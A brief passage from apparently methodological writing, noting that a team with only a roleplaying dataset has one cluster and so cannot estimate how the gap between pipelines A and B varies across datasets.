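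A team with only the roleplaying set has one cluster at this level. It can compare pipelines A and B on new roleplaying dialogues, but it has no data on how much the difference between them varies across datasets.
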